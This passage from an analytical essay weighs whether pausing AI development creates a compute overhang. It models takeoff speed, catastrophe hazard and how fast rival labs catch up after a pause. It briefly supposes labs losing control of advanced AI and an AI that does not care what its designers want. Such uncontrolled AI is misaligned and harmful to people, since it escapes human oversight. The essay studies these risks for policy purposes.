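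Altman's wording also combines the two kinds of lateness. The same participant proposed separating two worlds with ten-year timelines, one where researchers keep working and need the ten years, and one where they stop for ten years and then build advanced AI almost at once. In the first world, laboratories may have used the chips as they became available, and whether an overhang remains depends on what was delaying the laboratories. In the second, nobody has used the chips for research.

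Since 2023 companies have spent far more on compute. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. If training compute kept doubling every six months, as in the estimate that Gan cites, the largest training runs grew about 200-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2026. This racing has probably reduced one overhang, the gap between the largest run made and the largest that a company could afford, since a company that already spends on this scale has less room to multiply its spending quickly. But it has also enlarged another overhang, the stock of chips that could run copies of an advanced AI.

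Critics see Altman's interest in building more hardware as a sign of bad faith. A commenter in the same discussion asked why someone worried about a compute overhang would raise money for chip manufacturing, and Yudkowsky and Soares say Altman's own building programme showed that the overhang argument was an excuse. If Altman meant the gap between actual and affordable training runs, the programme is consistent with the argument as long as OpenAI uses the chips as soon as it gets them. The programme is hard to reconcile with a worry about how many chips will exist when advanced AI arrives. Either way, the overhang argument could be sound even if Altman is not sincere.

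OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also suggests that the most advanced projects may at some point need to agree to limit growth in the compute used to create new models. Unless the agreement also slowed chip purchases, this form of pacing would produce the overhang that short timelines were supposed to avoid.

### Belrose's case against a pause

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, expects a realistic pause to cover software but not hardware, because GPUs have many other uses and governments would find it much harder to stop work on them. Between 2006 and 2021, the GPU computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. If that continues, AI systems will run at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty years. If governments then lift the pause all at once, developers can immediately train much more powerful models, and a fast takeoff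 may follow.

The gains are smaller over the delays that governments and companies are now discussing. At the same rate of one doubling every 2.5 years, chips become 4 times better value in five years, about 1.7 times better in two years and 7 percent better in a 90-day waiting period. Better chips account for only about one in five of the doublings in Gan's estimate of the growth in training, and most of the rest presumably came from buying more chips. A short pause would therefore produce a large overhang only if companies kept buying chips that they may not use for frontier training.

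Belrose thinks lifting the pause gradually would only partly help. The hardware that companies may legally use would still improve faster than it would have without the pause, and politics might make the schedule hasty or haphazard. Any schedule that eventually returns to the old trend involves faster improvement, but a long one makes the difference small. Spread over ten years, the fourfold gain from a five-year pause adds about 15 percent a year to the normal improvement. The worry about politics is harder to answer. Besides lifting the pause gradually, an agreement could ration or destroy spare chips.

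Stein-Perlman replies that a cap on training runs leads to rapid progress later only if the cap ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if they can then return to where they would otherwise have been. If a cap is stable and nobody can evade it, it doesn't matter what developers would do without it. A full return is unlikely because developers learn from each run how to do the next. A run of 10^28 operations would go better for a laboratory that had done one of 10^27 the year before. AI progress also brings in revenue, investment, staff, data and better research tools, all of which speed up further progress, and a paused laboratory would get less of each. Stein-Perlman concludes that developers would partly catch up, but doesn't say how much.

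Other critics say that defenders of the overhang argument count the growth of one input and ignore the others. They argue that a pause would reduce demand for chips, chip factories, research and supporting infrastructure together, and that developers could not catch up immediately afterwards because some of this work has to happen in sequence. They add that a pause clearly helps if AI would otherwise have become dangerous during it, whereas nobody has yet shown how large a side effect the overhang would be. Defenders answer that any pause governments are likely to adopt would stop only the largest training runs, so customers would still buy AI services, hobbyists and companies would still make models more efficient, and manufacturers would see little change. Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different policies in mind. The critics are mostly right if a pause halts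 all capability research, but the defenders are mostly right if it only caps the largest runs.

Yudkowsky and Soares dispute that constant use of the world's hardware keeps progress gradual. They think intelligence probably has thresholds, like the one crossed when apes evolved into humans. An AI that needs much of the world's computing power to run might be just clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster and smarter AIs could soon follow. If training takes most of the hardware, that hardware can run copies of the AI once training ends. So racing ahead would not rule out a sudden jump, and they think it would also make the jump come sooner, while nobody knows how to make an AI care about what its designers want.

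This is a strong reply to the claim that developers should hurry to use up the overhang. It is weaker against Belrose, who says a pause would make a jump larger or more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that and still favour a pause, if they expect the extra years to be worth more than the lost smoothness. Thresholds do reduce that loss, however, because they would make progress less smooth even without a pause.

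### Other technologies

Heninger found no good example of a technology that grew steadily, paused because of outside intervention, and then grew rapidly back to its old trend because its inputs had improved in the meantime. He searched a database with 135 entries on cost and production and 21 case studies of technological progress, several hundred graphs in all. It would support Belrose if banned technologies usually caught up in this way after their bans ended.

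The closest match is the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when industry turned to the war, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and two years of very fast progress followed. The record still fell slightly short of its earlier trend, and it soon stalled again.

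The capacity of optical fibre cables looks much more like the feared pattern. It grew steadily, paused, and then grew rapidly until it was back on trend. The pause was technical, because moving to the next generation of cables took three changes at once, where earlier generations had mostly needed one. This is the clearest recovery in Heninger's search, but he sets it aside because he is interested in policy. It gives some support to the worry that AI held up by missing technical pieces could arrive abruptly. It provides little evidence about unused inputs, since the fibre engineers caught up by solving their design problems.

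Bans give even less support for overhang. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, though Heninger could not find the cost figures needed to tell whether producers had fallen behind and then caught up. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* discussed navies between the world wars. The American navy may have vaguely fit the overhang pattern, but the navies of the other great powers did not, and the tonnage a country builds depends mostly on the international situation.

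Heninger concludes that AI would more likely resume at its old rate or more slowly after a ban. The search justifies doubt about a full catch-up, but it is weak evidence about AI in particular. Few technologies have had a ban that governments fully lifted, and fewer still had an input that mattered as much as compute does to AI and kept getting cheaper throughout. The land speed record comes closest on both counts, and it is also the case where some catching up occurred.

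### Would companies stop buying chips?

Heninger also points out that cars built for the land speed record made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so engineers kept improving the engines regardless of what happened to the cars. AI, by contrast, is a major market for GPUs and the only market for some specialised chips. He argues that if AI research stopped, chips would improve more slowly, so there would be less hardware progress to catch up with if research resumed.

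How far purchases fall depends on what the chips are for. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI companies own 100 units of chips, half for research and half for customers, and buy another 60 units a year, split the same way. After two years without a pause they have 220 units, 110 of them for research. Now suppose that a government halts all capability research for those two years while customers' demand grows as before, from 50 units to 110. The companies can give customers the 50 units that researchers no longer need, so they have to buy only 10 more. Purchases over the two years fall from 120 units to 10, although research would have taken only 60 of the 120. When the halt ends, the companies own 110 units, all serving customers. To give research the 110 units it would have had without the halt, they would have to cut off every customer.

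The reply can be very strong if all research is halted. It is weaker under a cap, which lets companies buy chips for smaller experiments, and weaker still if freed chips make AI cheaper and customers want more of it. Purchases would also take time to change, because companies order chips and plan data centres well ahead. A 90-day waiting period would hardly affect them, although little could pile up in 90 days anyway.

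Chip purchases during a halt may depend most on how long companies expect it to last. If they know it will end in two years, they have reason to keep buying, because everyone will want chips when it ends and a company without them will fall behind. In the example, they might then still own 220 units, twice what customers need. If they think the halt may become permanent, as Heninger expects investors to, they will not pay for chips they might never use.

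When AI is late because an idea is missing, companies that have been stuck for years will also hesitate to buy chips for research, which limits Bostrom's original overhang. But they can't stock up for the date the idea will come, because nobody knows it in advance. A pause with a fixed end date could therefore leave a larger stock of chips than an equally long technical delay, and a pause with no end date could leave a smaller one.

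## How fast progress resumes: a worked comparison

If chips pile up during a pause, laboratories can advance faster afterward than they would have without the pause. How much faster depends on how strongly research responds to extra computing power and on how much work the laboratories missed. We can use Gan's model of a single laboratory to calculate the difference, and the same equations can describe a laboratory that is late because its research is hard.

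### The model

The clock starts when takeoff does, at the Automated Coder milestone. Capability, F, runs from 0 at that point to 1 at the end of takeoff. Two equations govern the climb, with time t in months:

K(t) = K₀e^(Gt)

dF/dt = φ(F)(xK)^ε

By the first equation, compute grows at a steady rate. By the second, capability rises faster when more compute goes into research and when the models helping with the research are better. The symbols are:

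- K is the laboratory's compute and K₀ is the amount it starts with. G is the growth rate. Compute doubles every six months, so G is ln 2 / 6, or about 0.116 a month.
- x is the share of compute that goes to capability research. At full speed this is 50 percent, with 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers.
- ε measures how strongly research speed responds to compute. It is 0.5, so four times the compute makes research only twice as fast.
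- φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of capability F, for a given amount of compute. It equals θe^(ρF), where ρ is ln 10, so research is ten times as fast with the final model as with the first. The constant θ sets the overall speed.

The term (xK)^ε is the laboratory's research capacity. Compute quadruples every year, so research capacity doubles every year. It grows at a rate of γ = εG, or ln 2 / 12 a month, so e^(γt) is 1 at the start, 2 after a year and 4 after two years.

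At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months. Research is 28 times as fast at the end as at the start, because capacity has grown 2.8-fold and better models have made that capacity ten times as productive. The laboratory therefore needs 15.1 months for the first half of the capability scale and 2.9 months for the second.

These inputs are judgements rather than estimates. The 18 months come from the AI Futures Project, which gave the figure "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed. Gan chose the exponent of 0.5, the tenfold gain from better models and the compute shares as illustrations. The model is much more useful for comparing kinds of delay under the same assumptions than for predicting dates.

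### A one-year pause

To find out when the laboratory reaches each level, rearrange the second equation:

dF/φ(F) = (xK₀)^ε e^(γt) dt

The left side is the research work each small advance requires. The right side is the work the laboratory does in each small stretch of time. The sum of the right side from the start to month t is proportional to e^(γt) − 1. This expression equals 1 after twelve months, so one unit is the work the laboratory does in its first year at full speed. The whole takeoff requires 2^1.5 − 1, or about 1.83 units.

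Suppose the laboratory stops capability research for the first twelve months while its compute keeps growing. It misses one unit of work, but its research capacity doubles in the meantime, so it could do two units in the next year. The climb requires only 1.83 units, so the laboratory finishes it in about 11.2 months after resuming, instead of 18.

The same reasoning works for any pause. Let the pause begin in month z and last δ months. Call the date on which the laboratory reaches level F at full speed t₀, and the date on which it reaches that level with the pause t_p. With the pause, it does e^(γz) − 1 units of work beforehand and e^(γt_p) − e^(γ(z+δ)) afterwards, and these must add up to the e^(γt₀) − 1 that level F requires. Rearranging gives

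e^(γt_p) = e^(γt₀) + C, where C = e^(γz)(e^(γδ) − 1).

C is the work missed during the pause, and it equals 1 for a twelve-month pause at the start. Takeoff would end at t₀ = 18 months without the pause, so e^(γt_p) is 2.83 + 1 = 3.83, and the end date with the pause, t_p, is about 23.2 months. A year's pause therefore delays the end of takeoff by only 5.2 months.

The first advances still come a full year late, which matters if a rival is close behind. This model doesn't include a rival, but *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper, adds one.

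Longer pauses shorten the climb much more. By the same equation, it takes 6.5 months after a two-year pause and less than one month after a five-year pause. The five-year figure requires compute to grow a thousandfold during the pause, because Gan assumes it grows at the same rate regardless of the rules. If companies bought fewer chips and compute grew half as fast during a one-year pause, the climb would take about 14.4 months. If compute did not grow at all during that year, the climb would take the full 18 months, and takeoff would end in month 30.

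### The same lateness from harder research

Now suppose that nobody pauses, but every step requires M times as much work. This divides φ(F) by M, and the date t_h on which the laboratory reaches level F follows from

e^(γt_h) − 1 = M(e^(γt₀) − 1).

M has to be 2.83 / 1.83, or about 1.55, for takeoff to end in month 23.2, as it does after the one-year pause. Gan does not compare these two cases, so the dates in the table come from applying the paper's equations to both.

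| | Full speed | One-year pause at the start | Every step 1.55 times harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff ends | Month 18.0 | Month 23.2 | Month 23.2 |
| Time spent climbing | 18.0 months | 11.2 months | 23.2 months |
| Halfway point | Month 15.1 | Month 21.1 | Month 19.9 |
| Second half of the scale | 2.9 months | 2.1 months | 3.4 months |

The two late laboratories reach the top of the scale on the same day with the same amount of compute. But the laboratory that paused passes through the second half of the scale in 2.1 months, while the one with the harder problem takes 3.4 months. People in the harder world also see every intermediate level of AI earlier. After twelve months, their laboratory is a sixth of the way up the scale, while the paused one has not moved.

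At least in this model, a delay caused by uniformly harder research gives society more time with nearly superhuman AI than an equally long delay caused by a pause. A government that ordered a pause hoping for the slower takeoff of a world where research is harder would get a faster one, unless it also limited how quickly research could resume.

Pacing can reproduce the harder world exactly. If a rule lowers the research share from x₀ to a constant x, the dates follow the equation for harder research, with M = (x₀/x)^ε. A cut from 50 percent of compute to about 21 percent gives an M of 1.55, so the laboratory follows the same path as if every step were 1.55 times harder. The AI Futures Project criticises such constant cuts because most of the time they add comes at relatively low capability levels, where it is worth least. In this calculation, too, 4.8 of the 5.2 extra months come in the first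 half of the scale. The same criticism applies to technical lateness when the extra difficulty is spread evenly.

The two paths stay identical only while the cut is in force. Suppose the government restores the full research share after twelve months. The laboratory has by then missed about 0.35 units of work, and it then follows the pause equation with C = 0.35. Takeoff ends in month 20, and the second half of the scale takes 2.6 months, which is faster than if the government had never intervened. No government decision can remove a technical difficulty in this way. A company could also offset this cut by buying more chips, though it would need about 2.4 times as many.

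A delay caused by a missing idea has the same effect as a pause. If researchers try for a year and achieve nothing until somebody finds the idea, φ(F) is zero for that year and then returns to normal. The laboratory loses the same unit of work as if it had stopped voluntarily, and it progresses just as fast afterwards. In these equations, how quickly progress resumes therefore depends on whether it stopped or only slowed, and on how much compute grew in the meantime. The cause of the delay matters indirectly, for example by affecting whether companies keep buying chips and whether anyone can control the restart.

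### When safety research achieves nothing

A faster climb after a pause is usually the reason to fear an overhang. To find out what speed alone does to the risk, Gan considers the case in which safety research yields no protection at all. (If it does yield protection, a pause helps mainly through what people learn.) The total hazard of a takeoff without a pause is then

H = ∫h(F)t′(F)dF + ∫k(F)dF.

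Here h(F) is the monthly state hazard at capability F, and t′(F) is the number of months the laboratory spends per unit of capability. The second integral is the step hazard, which does not depend on time. At full speed the two integrals are equal and together give a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The hazard rises steeply with capability, so three quarters of it comes in the last three months.

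A pause at the start holds the laboratory at a level where its model is still fairly harmless. The state hazard there is only 0.00235 a month, so a year of waiting adds 0.028 to the total hazard. Afterwards, the laboratory spends less time at every dangerous level, which subtracts 0.201. The net reduction of 0.173 lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70.3 percent, even though nobody has learned anything about safety.

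Harder research has the opposite effect. The laboratory that needs 1.55 times as much work faces the same hazards at each capability level but spends longer at every level. This adds about 0.121 to the total hazard and raises the probability of catastrophe to about 77.8 percent. The two late laboratories finish on the same day, but the risk is seven and a half percentage points lower for the one that paused.

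Pacing also raises the risk in this case. When Gan cuts the research share to 7.7 percent, so that takeoff ends in month 30, the probability rises by 5.4 points. If the laboratory may use only models from 21 months earlier for its research, it rises by 16.8 points, because this rule adds time late in takeoff, when the models are most dangerous. Prolonging takeoff is worthwhile only if safety research is productive, but an early pause can be worthwhile without it because it moves time from the dangerous levels to a safe one.

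The pause is beneficial only because chips accumulate during it, which lets the laboratory move faster through the levels where its models are dangerous. This is the opposite of the usual worry about overhangs. If compute stood still during the pause, the waiting would add 0.028 with nothing to offset it, and the risk would rise by about 0.7 points.

The benefit also depends on pausing early. A pause reduces later hazard by about the same amount whenever it starts, but the hazard of waiting grows with the capability of the laboratory's existing model. A twelve-month pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the overall risk. By month 15 the state hazard is about 0.051 a month, more than twenty times as high as at the start. A year of waiting then adds about 0.62 to the total hazard and removes only 0.25, so the probability of catastrophe rises by 7.7 points. Plan A places its pause late in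 takeoff, so any benefit has to come from what people do during the pause.

If the hazard did not rise with capability, even an early pause would do harm, because the laboratory would spend 5.2 more months in takeoff and each month would be as dangerous as any other.

Some other inputs matter less. When full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the early pause still helps, but it lowers the probability of catastrophe by only 2.3 points, and the latest useful start moves to month 30. The 75 percent figure is high compared with the surveys Gan cites, in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10 percent. But the early pause removes about an eighth of the total hazard, however large that hazard is. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent, the pause would lower it to about 8.8 percent.

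The result becomes hard to believe for long pauses. For a five-year pause at the start, the same equations give a takeoff of less than a month and a probability of catastrophe of about 59 percent, well below the 70 percent for a one-year pause. Few people who worry about losing control of AI would feel safer with a one-month takeoff that nobody had learned anything to prepare for. Presumably they think rushing makes each advance more dangerous, which the model assumes is false.

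### If haste makes each advance more dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, relax this assumption in a more general model of technology. The monthly hazard from advancing is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Making an advance twice as fast multiplies the monthly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time society bears it, so the total hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). Speed makes no difference if ζ = 1, which is Gan's assumption. Going faster lowers the total hazard if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1.

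They interpret ζ by imagining risky experiments that people could run one after another or all at once. How dangerous it is to run them together depends partly on whether one precaution covers them all. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every biological experiment under way, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. AI has precautions of both kinds. Good computer security can protect several new models at once, but people must test each model separately. Extra chips alone do not provide more people who can judge the results.

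The AI Futures Project gives some reason to think that ζ is above 1. It expects that keeping the risk to even 1 percent a month might be extremely difficult because AI will change so rapidly during takeoff. For example, a company might need a plan for a training run that produces a more capable model than anyone expected. When such surprises come closer together, the next one is more likely to come before people have dealt with the last.

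Adding ζ to Gan's equations shows how much ζ matters. The step hazard at each level is rescaled so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk.

| Change in the probability of catastrophe, with no safety learned | ζ = 1 | ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-year pause at the start | −4.7 points | +2.7 points |
| Every step 1.55 times harder | +2.8 points | +0.5 points |

The early pause stops helping when ζ reaches about 1.64. At ζ = 2, where doubling the speed doubles the total hazard of an advance, the pause is worse than an equal delay caused by harder research. So whether a pause or a harder problem leads to a safer takeoff depends on ζ, which nobody has measured for AI. Someone who uses the overhang argument against an early pause needs to believe that danger rises considerably more than proportionally with speed, or that the pause would last much longer than a year and end with a much faster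 climb.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that a society with good policies would spend more on safety when it sees progress speeding up. In their model, this can make faster progress safer even when ζ is somewhat above 1. This result requires policymakers to weigh safety against consumption sensibly and respond at once, which may be too much to expect in the months after a pause ends. The newer version of their paper (2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, because stagnation is not safe if dangerous technology already exists. In Gan's scenario, stagnation at the start is very nearly safe, so the timing of the pause matters a lot.

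### A model in which pauses backfire

An older blog post, *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, is much more pessimistic about pauses. It measures danger by the maximum speed of takeoff and does not calculate a probability of catastrophe.

In this model, capability is the sum of the logarithms of three things: the money spent on training, the computation each dollar buys, and the capability software gets from each unit of computation. Takeoff begins when the total reaches a fixed level. Each of the three has a limited reserve of possible improvement, and whatever remains when takeoff begins is an overhang. Because the level is fixed, a laboratory that reaches it having used less of one reserve must have used more of the others. If a pause holds back software research, more of the capability needed for takeoff has to come from money and better chips, which leaves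 more of the software reserve unused when takeoff begins. AI researchers can use up this reserve fastest because they do not have to wait for anyone to build a factory or a data centre.

Larger training budgets also increase how much research AI can do. A laboratory that spends a hundred times as much on training needs a computer that can run about ten times as many copies of the finished model. Because of diminishing returns, these copies do about three times as much research.

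The author simulated faster investment, which is supposed to resemble a pause on software research, rather than a pause itself. When laboratories use up the investment reserve three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Without the effect of the extra copies, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. Most of the danger in this model therefore comes from the number of copies, but the author concedes that the model may greatly overestimate that effect. Several parameters are arbitrary, and the author says the post took 33 hours of work and could be wrong in important ways.

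Gan's model has no separate software reserve, because research productivity depends only on the capability already reached. After a one-year pause, the laboratory climbs at twice full speed at first and at about 1.35 times full speed near the end. These figures are too low if a pause also leaves many easy software improvements for AI to find. But if the pause covered all capability research, including the large training runs that turn money and chips into capability, AI would not reach the threshold by another route. The backfire argument applies best to a rule that restricts research on algorithms but lets training runs keep growing, which is roughly the opposite of a cap on training runs.

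The argument also changes if software progress is slow for technical reasons. In the post, the speed of takeoff depends on the remaining reserve of possible software improvements multiplied by the rate at which AI can use it. A pause on software research leaves a larger reserve. It also raises the rate, because larger budgets have to make up for the missing software progress, and laboratories can then run more copies of the AI. If software is hard to improve, the reserve and the number of copies are also larger when takeoff begins, but each AI researcher uses up the reserve more slowly because it faces the same difficulty. Only a difficulty that disappears at about the time takeoff begins, such as the lack of an idea that somebody then finds, would have the same effect as a pause.

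One reader objected that the post treats the investment reserve as fixed, although it grows as the world spends more on AI chips. Spending more now would leave that reserve less time to grow, so the post underestimates the benefit of investing early. Another reader pointed out that technical limits determine the speed of takeoff only if nobody is in control, and that a pause with strong coordination might help people gain control.

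In Gan's equations, compute quadruples during a one-year pause, so a laboratory can then follow the original 18-month schedule with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. A government that feared a fast restart could limit research to 12.5 percent and leave the rest for customers and safety work. If ζ is 2 and nobody learns anything about safety, a restart under this limit would raise the probability of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points instead of 2.7. But the government would have to enforce the limit for the whole 18 months, and any company that broke it could advance at twice the permitted speed.

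## How capability spreads while the leader stands still

Gan's equations describe a laboratory with no rivals, so it loses only time by pausing. How long a real leader can wait depends on how much its rivals copy from it.

### Routes from leader to follower

Ideas spread when researchers publish papers, talk to each other and change jobs. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI, describes academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. They had little public information to work from. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI suggests that one laboratory's success may itself speed up the others by showing that the thing can be done.

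Followers can also train on the outputs of a leader's model, a method called distillation. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents describes increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It works best for narrow skills. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scores 97.3 percent on a set of mathematics problems, and a far smaller model trained on its outputs scores 83.9 percent. On a test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek-R1 scores 71.5 percent and the smaller model 33.8 percent.

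Theft would let a follower skip the training. The AI Futures Project judges that American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state, so China might obtain superhuman models right after American companies build them.

Better chips and algorithms help followers too, whoever develops them. If a dollar buys twice as much computing power every 2.5 years, the rate in Belrose's argument, the same training run costs about 24 percent less each year. Better algorithms also reduce the number of operations a given capability requires. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute beside each model's score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

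- Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) scores 142.0 and took about 3.3 × 10^25 operations to train. Three months later, a new version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2 with about an eighth as many.
- GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.0 and took perhaps 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148.2 with about an eleventh as many.

Two pairs of models do not give a reliable rate. If xAI's Grok 4 replaces GPT-5 as the leader, the compute saving is 86-fold, because Grok 4 took far more compute and scores slightly below Kimi K2.5. The figures also leave out the experiments that use most of a laboratory's compute, and they cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of copying. A simpler measure is how long a capability takes to reach ordinary hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer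 graphics card were matching frontier performance within a year as of August 2025.

### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of the lag compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, as in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

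| Comparison | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 on average |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models in hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 and the American model it matched, June 2026 | CAISI | About 6 overall, 4 in hacking |
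| Open and closed models, public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 |
| Open and closed models, private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 |

Followers compare better with the leaders on public tests than on private ones, probably because developers can train towards public tests. GLM-5.2 slightly outscores Claude Opus 4.8 on a public science test that CAISI ran, 91.4 percent to 90.9, but trails it by 41.7 percent to 60.7 on CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language. In July 2026, Kimi K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a public ranking of text models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But British and American government testers found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models that month, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment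 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Percentage gaps can mislead even more. *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the index put the best Chinese model 2.7 percent behind the best American one. That could mean a lag of weeks or of a year, depending on how fast scores are rising.

Judging by these figures, the lag seems to be roughly four to ten months. But they all measure the distance to a leader that is still advancing. No leading country has stopped, so nobody has observed how long it takes to catch up with one that has.

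### The follower equation

To get from a lead to a catch-up time, *Agreements Have a Clock* splits the follower's progress into two parts:

dF_B/dt = a_B e^(γt) φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ max(F − F_B, 0)

Here F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The first term is the follower's own research, which speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve. The constant a_B sets the overall speed of that research. The second term is diffusion, which closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month, about 10.6 percent in Gan's calibration. This term falls to zero if the follower catches up.

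The effect is easier to see if the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, a, and the initial gap is 100 points. A follower that stays six months behind a moving leader but needs twelve months to reach a halted one must have an a of about 3.4 points a month and a δ of about 13.3 percent. Before the halt, the follower gains 3.4 points a month from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion, which together match the leader's speed of 16.7 and keep the gap at six months. After the halt, it gains 69 points in the first six months but only 31 in the next six, because there is less left to copy.

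Diffusion provides 80 percent of the follower's initial progress in this simple version and 81 percent in Gan's full model. Gan inferred that share rather than measuring it, by taking the six-month lead and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and solving for the amount of diffusion that makes them consistent. The AI Futures Project estimates the catch-up time at "approximately a year" without a calculation, so both sources rely on the same judgement.

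With constant speeds, catch-up time equals the lead multiplied by ln(1/(1 − s))/s, where s is diffusion's share of the follower's progress. Applying this to leads within the measured range gives:

| Lead | s = 25% | s = 50% | s = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.6 months | 5.5 months | 8.0 months |
| 7 months | 8.1 months | 9.7 months | 14.1 months |
| 9 months | 10.4 months | 12.5 months | 18.1 months |

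A leader that relied on having a year could be wrong by half a year in either direction.

A year may be too long. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same date and capability. Research speed in this model grows with the square root of compute, so that pace corresponds to 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Epoch AI says Chinese and open-model companies have about a tenth of the compute of the frontier companies, which would give them 32 percent of the leader's pace. Gan reports catch-up times of 9.1 months for a follower at 27 percent and 7.6 months for one at 42 percent, both starting six months behind. A follower with a tenth of the compute would therefore need about eight and a half months. It might need longer if its researchers are less productive than its compute suggests, and Epoch AI thinks the richer laboratories probably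 have better researchers.

### The same slowdown with different causes

If the leader drops to half speed because research has become twice as hard for everyone, the follower's own research also slows by half. The gap then shrinks from 100 points to 50, but the leader takes twice as long to cover each point, so the follower remains six months behind. If the leader then stopped, the follower would still need twelve months to catch up. When progress is slow but steady, followers do not necessarily gain time on the leader.

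If the leader slows down by choice while its rival does not, the gap shrinks to about 37 points and stays there. The leader is never overtaken, but the time its rival would need to catch up falls from twelve months to just under seven, which leaves the leader much less room to pause later. If both agree to halve their research speed, the effect on the lead is the same as if the research were harder.

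In Gan's full model, the leader gets overtaken if it slows below about 13 percent of full speed, which corresponds to using 0.86 percent of its compute for capability research. At 0.5 percent, it loses first place after about 20 months. One-sided pacing above the limit therefore keeps the leader ahead, while a one-sided pause in the same calibration lets the follower overtake it after twelve months.

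A leader that is overtaken during a pause might regain its lead, because once the follower is in front, it has nobody to copy and must rely on its own slow research. Gan simulates a leader that waits for 36 months, well past the point where the follower overtakes it, and finds that the leader still completes takeoff first, in month 39.6. A real leader might recover even faster by copying the follower, since Epoch AI points out that ideas flow in both directions. Regaining the lead would matter less if the follower could do something irreversible while it is ahead. Gan's result also depends on the follower's own research being as weak as the simulation assumes.

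If a technical problem stops the leader, followers catch up much as they would during a deliberate pause, and then get stuck on the same problem. After five years, many companies could be at the frontier, all with models that the world has had five years to get used to. None of them could distil or steal a more advanced model, because nobody would have built one. The number of companies at the frontier starts to matter when somebody finds the missing idea, because the finder's lead lasts only until the others reproduce it. With reasoning models, that took months. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, traces a similar pattern in the history of open models, which narrowed the gap with one generation of closed models before the next pulled ahead.

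Under a shared pause, the leading countries stay where they are while outsiders gain on them. An outsider that starts twice as far behind as the follower in the example, does research at a tenth of the follower's speed, and copies at the same rate would reach the frozen frontier in about 33 months, well within the five years of Plan A's pause. It would probably take longer, because a small project lacks the compute to use everything it could copy. Once there, the outsider could try to go further using methods that the paused countries may already know to work, whereas at a technical wall it would have nothing to try.

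An agreement to pause also becomes harder to sustain as the weaker country's compute grows, because that country could secretly overtake the other in less time. The time it would need falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

### Does delay lower the bar every year?

A common objection to pauses is that a dangerous project gets cheaper with each year of waiting, so more people can attempt it. Proponents of this objection sometimes point to the atomic bomb. Without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have come some years later, but perhaps to several countries at once.

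As an invented example, suppose a dangerous model would cost $1 billion to train with today's methods. If only chips improve, at Belrose's rate, it will cost $250 million in five years. If algorithms also become twice as efficient every year, it will cost about $8 million. The $250 million figure is closer to what would happen if all capability research stopped everywhere, and the $8 million figure is closer to what would happen under a cap on the largest training runs, because companies would keep improving their methods. The objection is therefore much stronger against a cap than against a full halt, unless somebody also enforces the cap on small projects.

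But the bar would also fall without a delay, and probably faster, since frontier research produces better methods and better models to distil. A small project that succeeds during a delay will be at or near the frontier. Without the delay, the leading laboratories would already have newer models, which might help to defend against the project, provided the laboratories had not lost control of them. An opponent of pauses has to argue that stronger defenders would be worth more than the extra time a delay provides.

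The objection takes another form when the delay is technical. Until someone finds the missing idea, nobody can build the dangerous model at any price. If the idea appears in year five, the first such model might cost only $8 million. During a deliberate pause, by contrast, outsiders can build the model whenever they decide to pay for it, and the price keeps falling.

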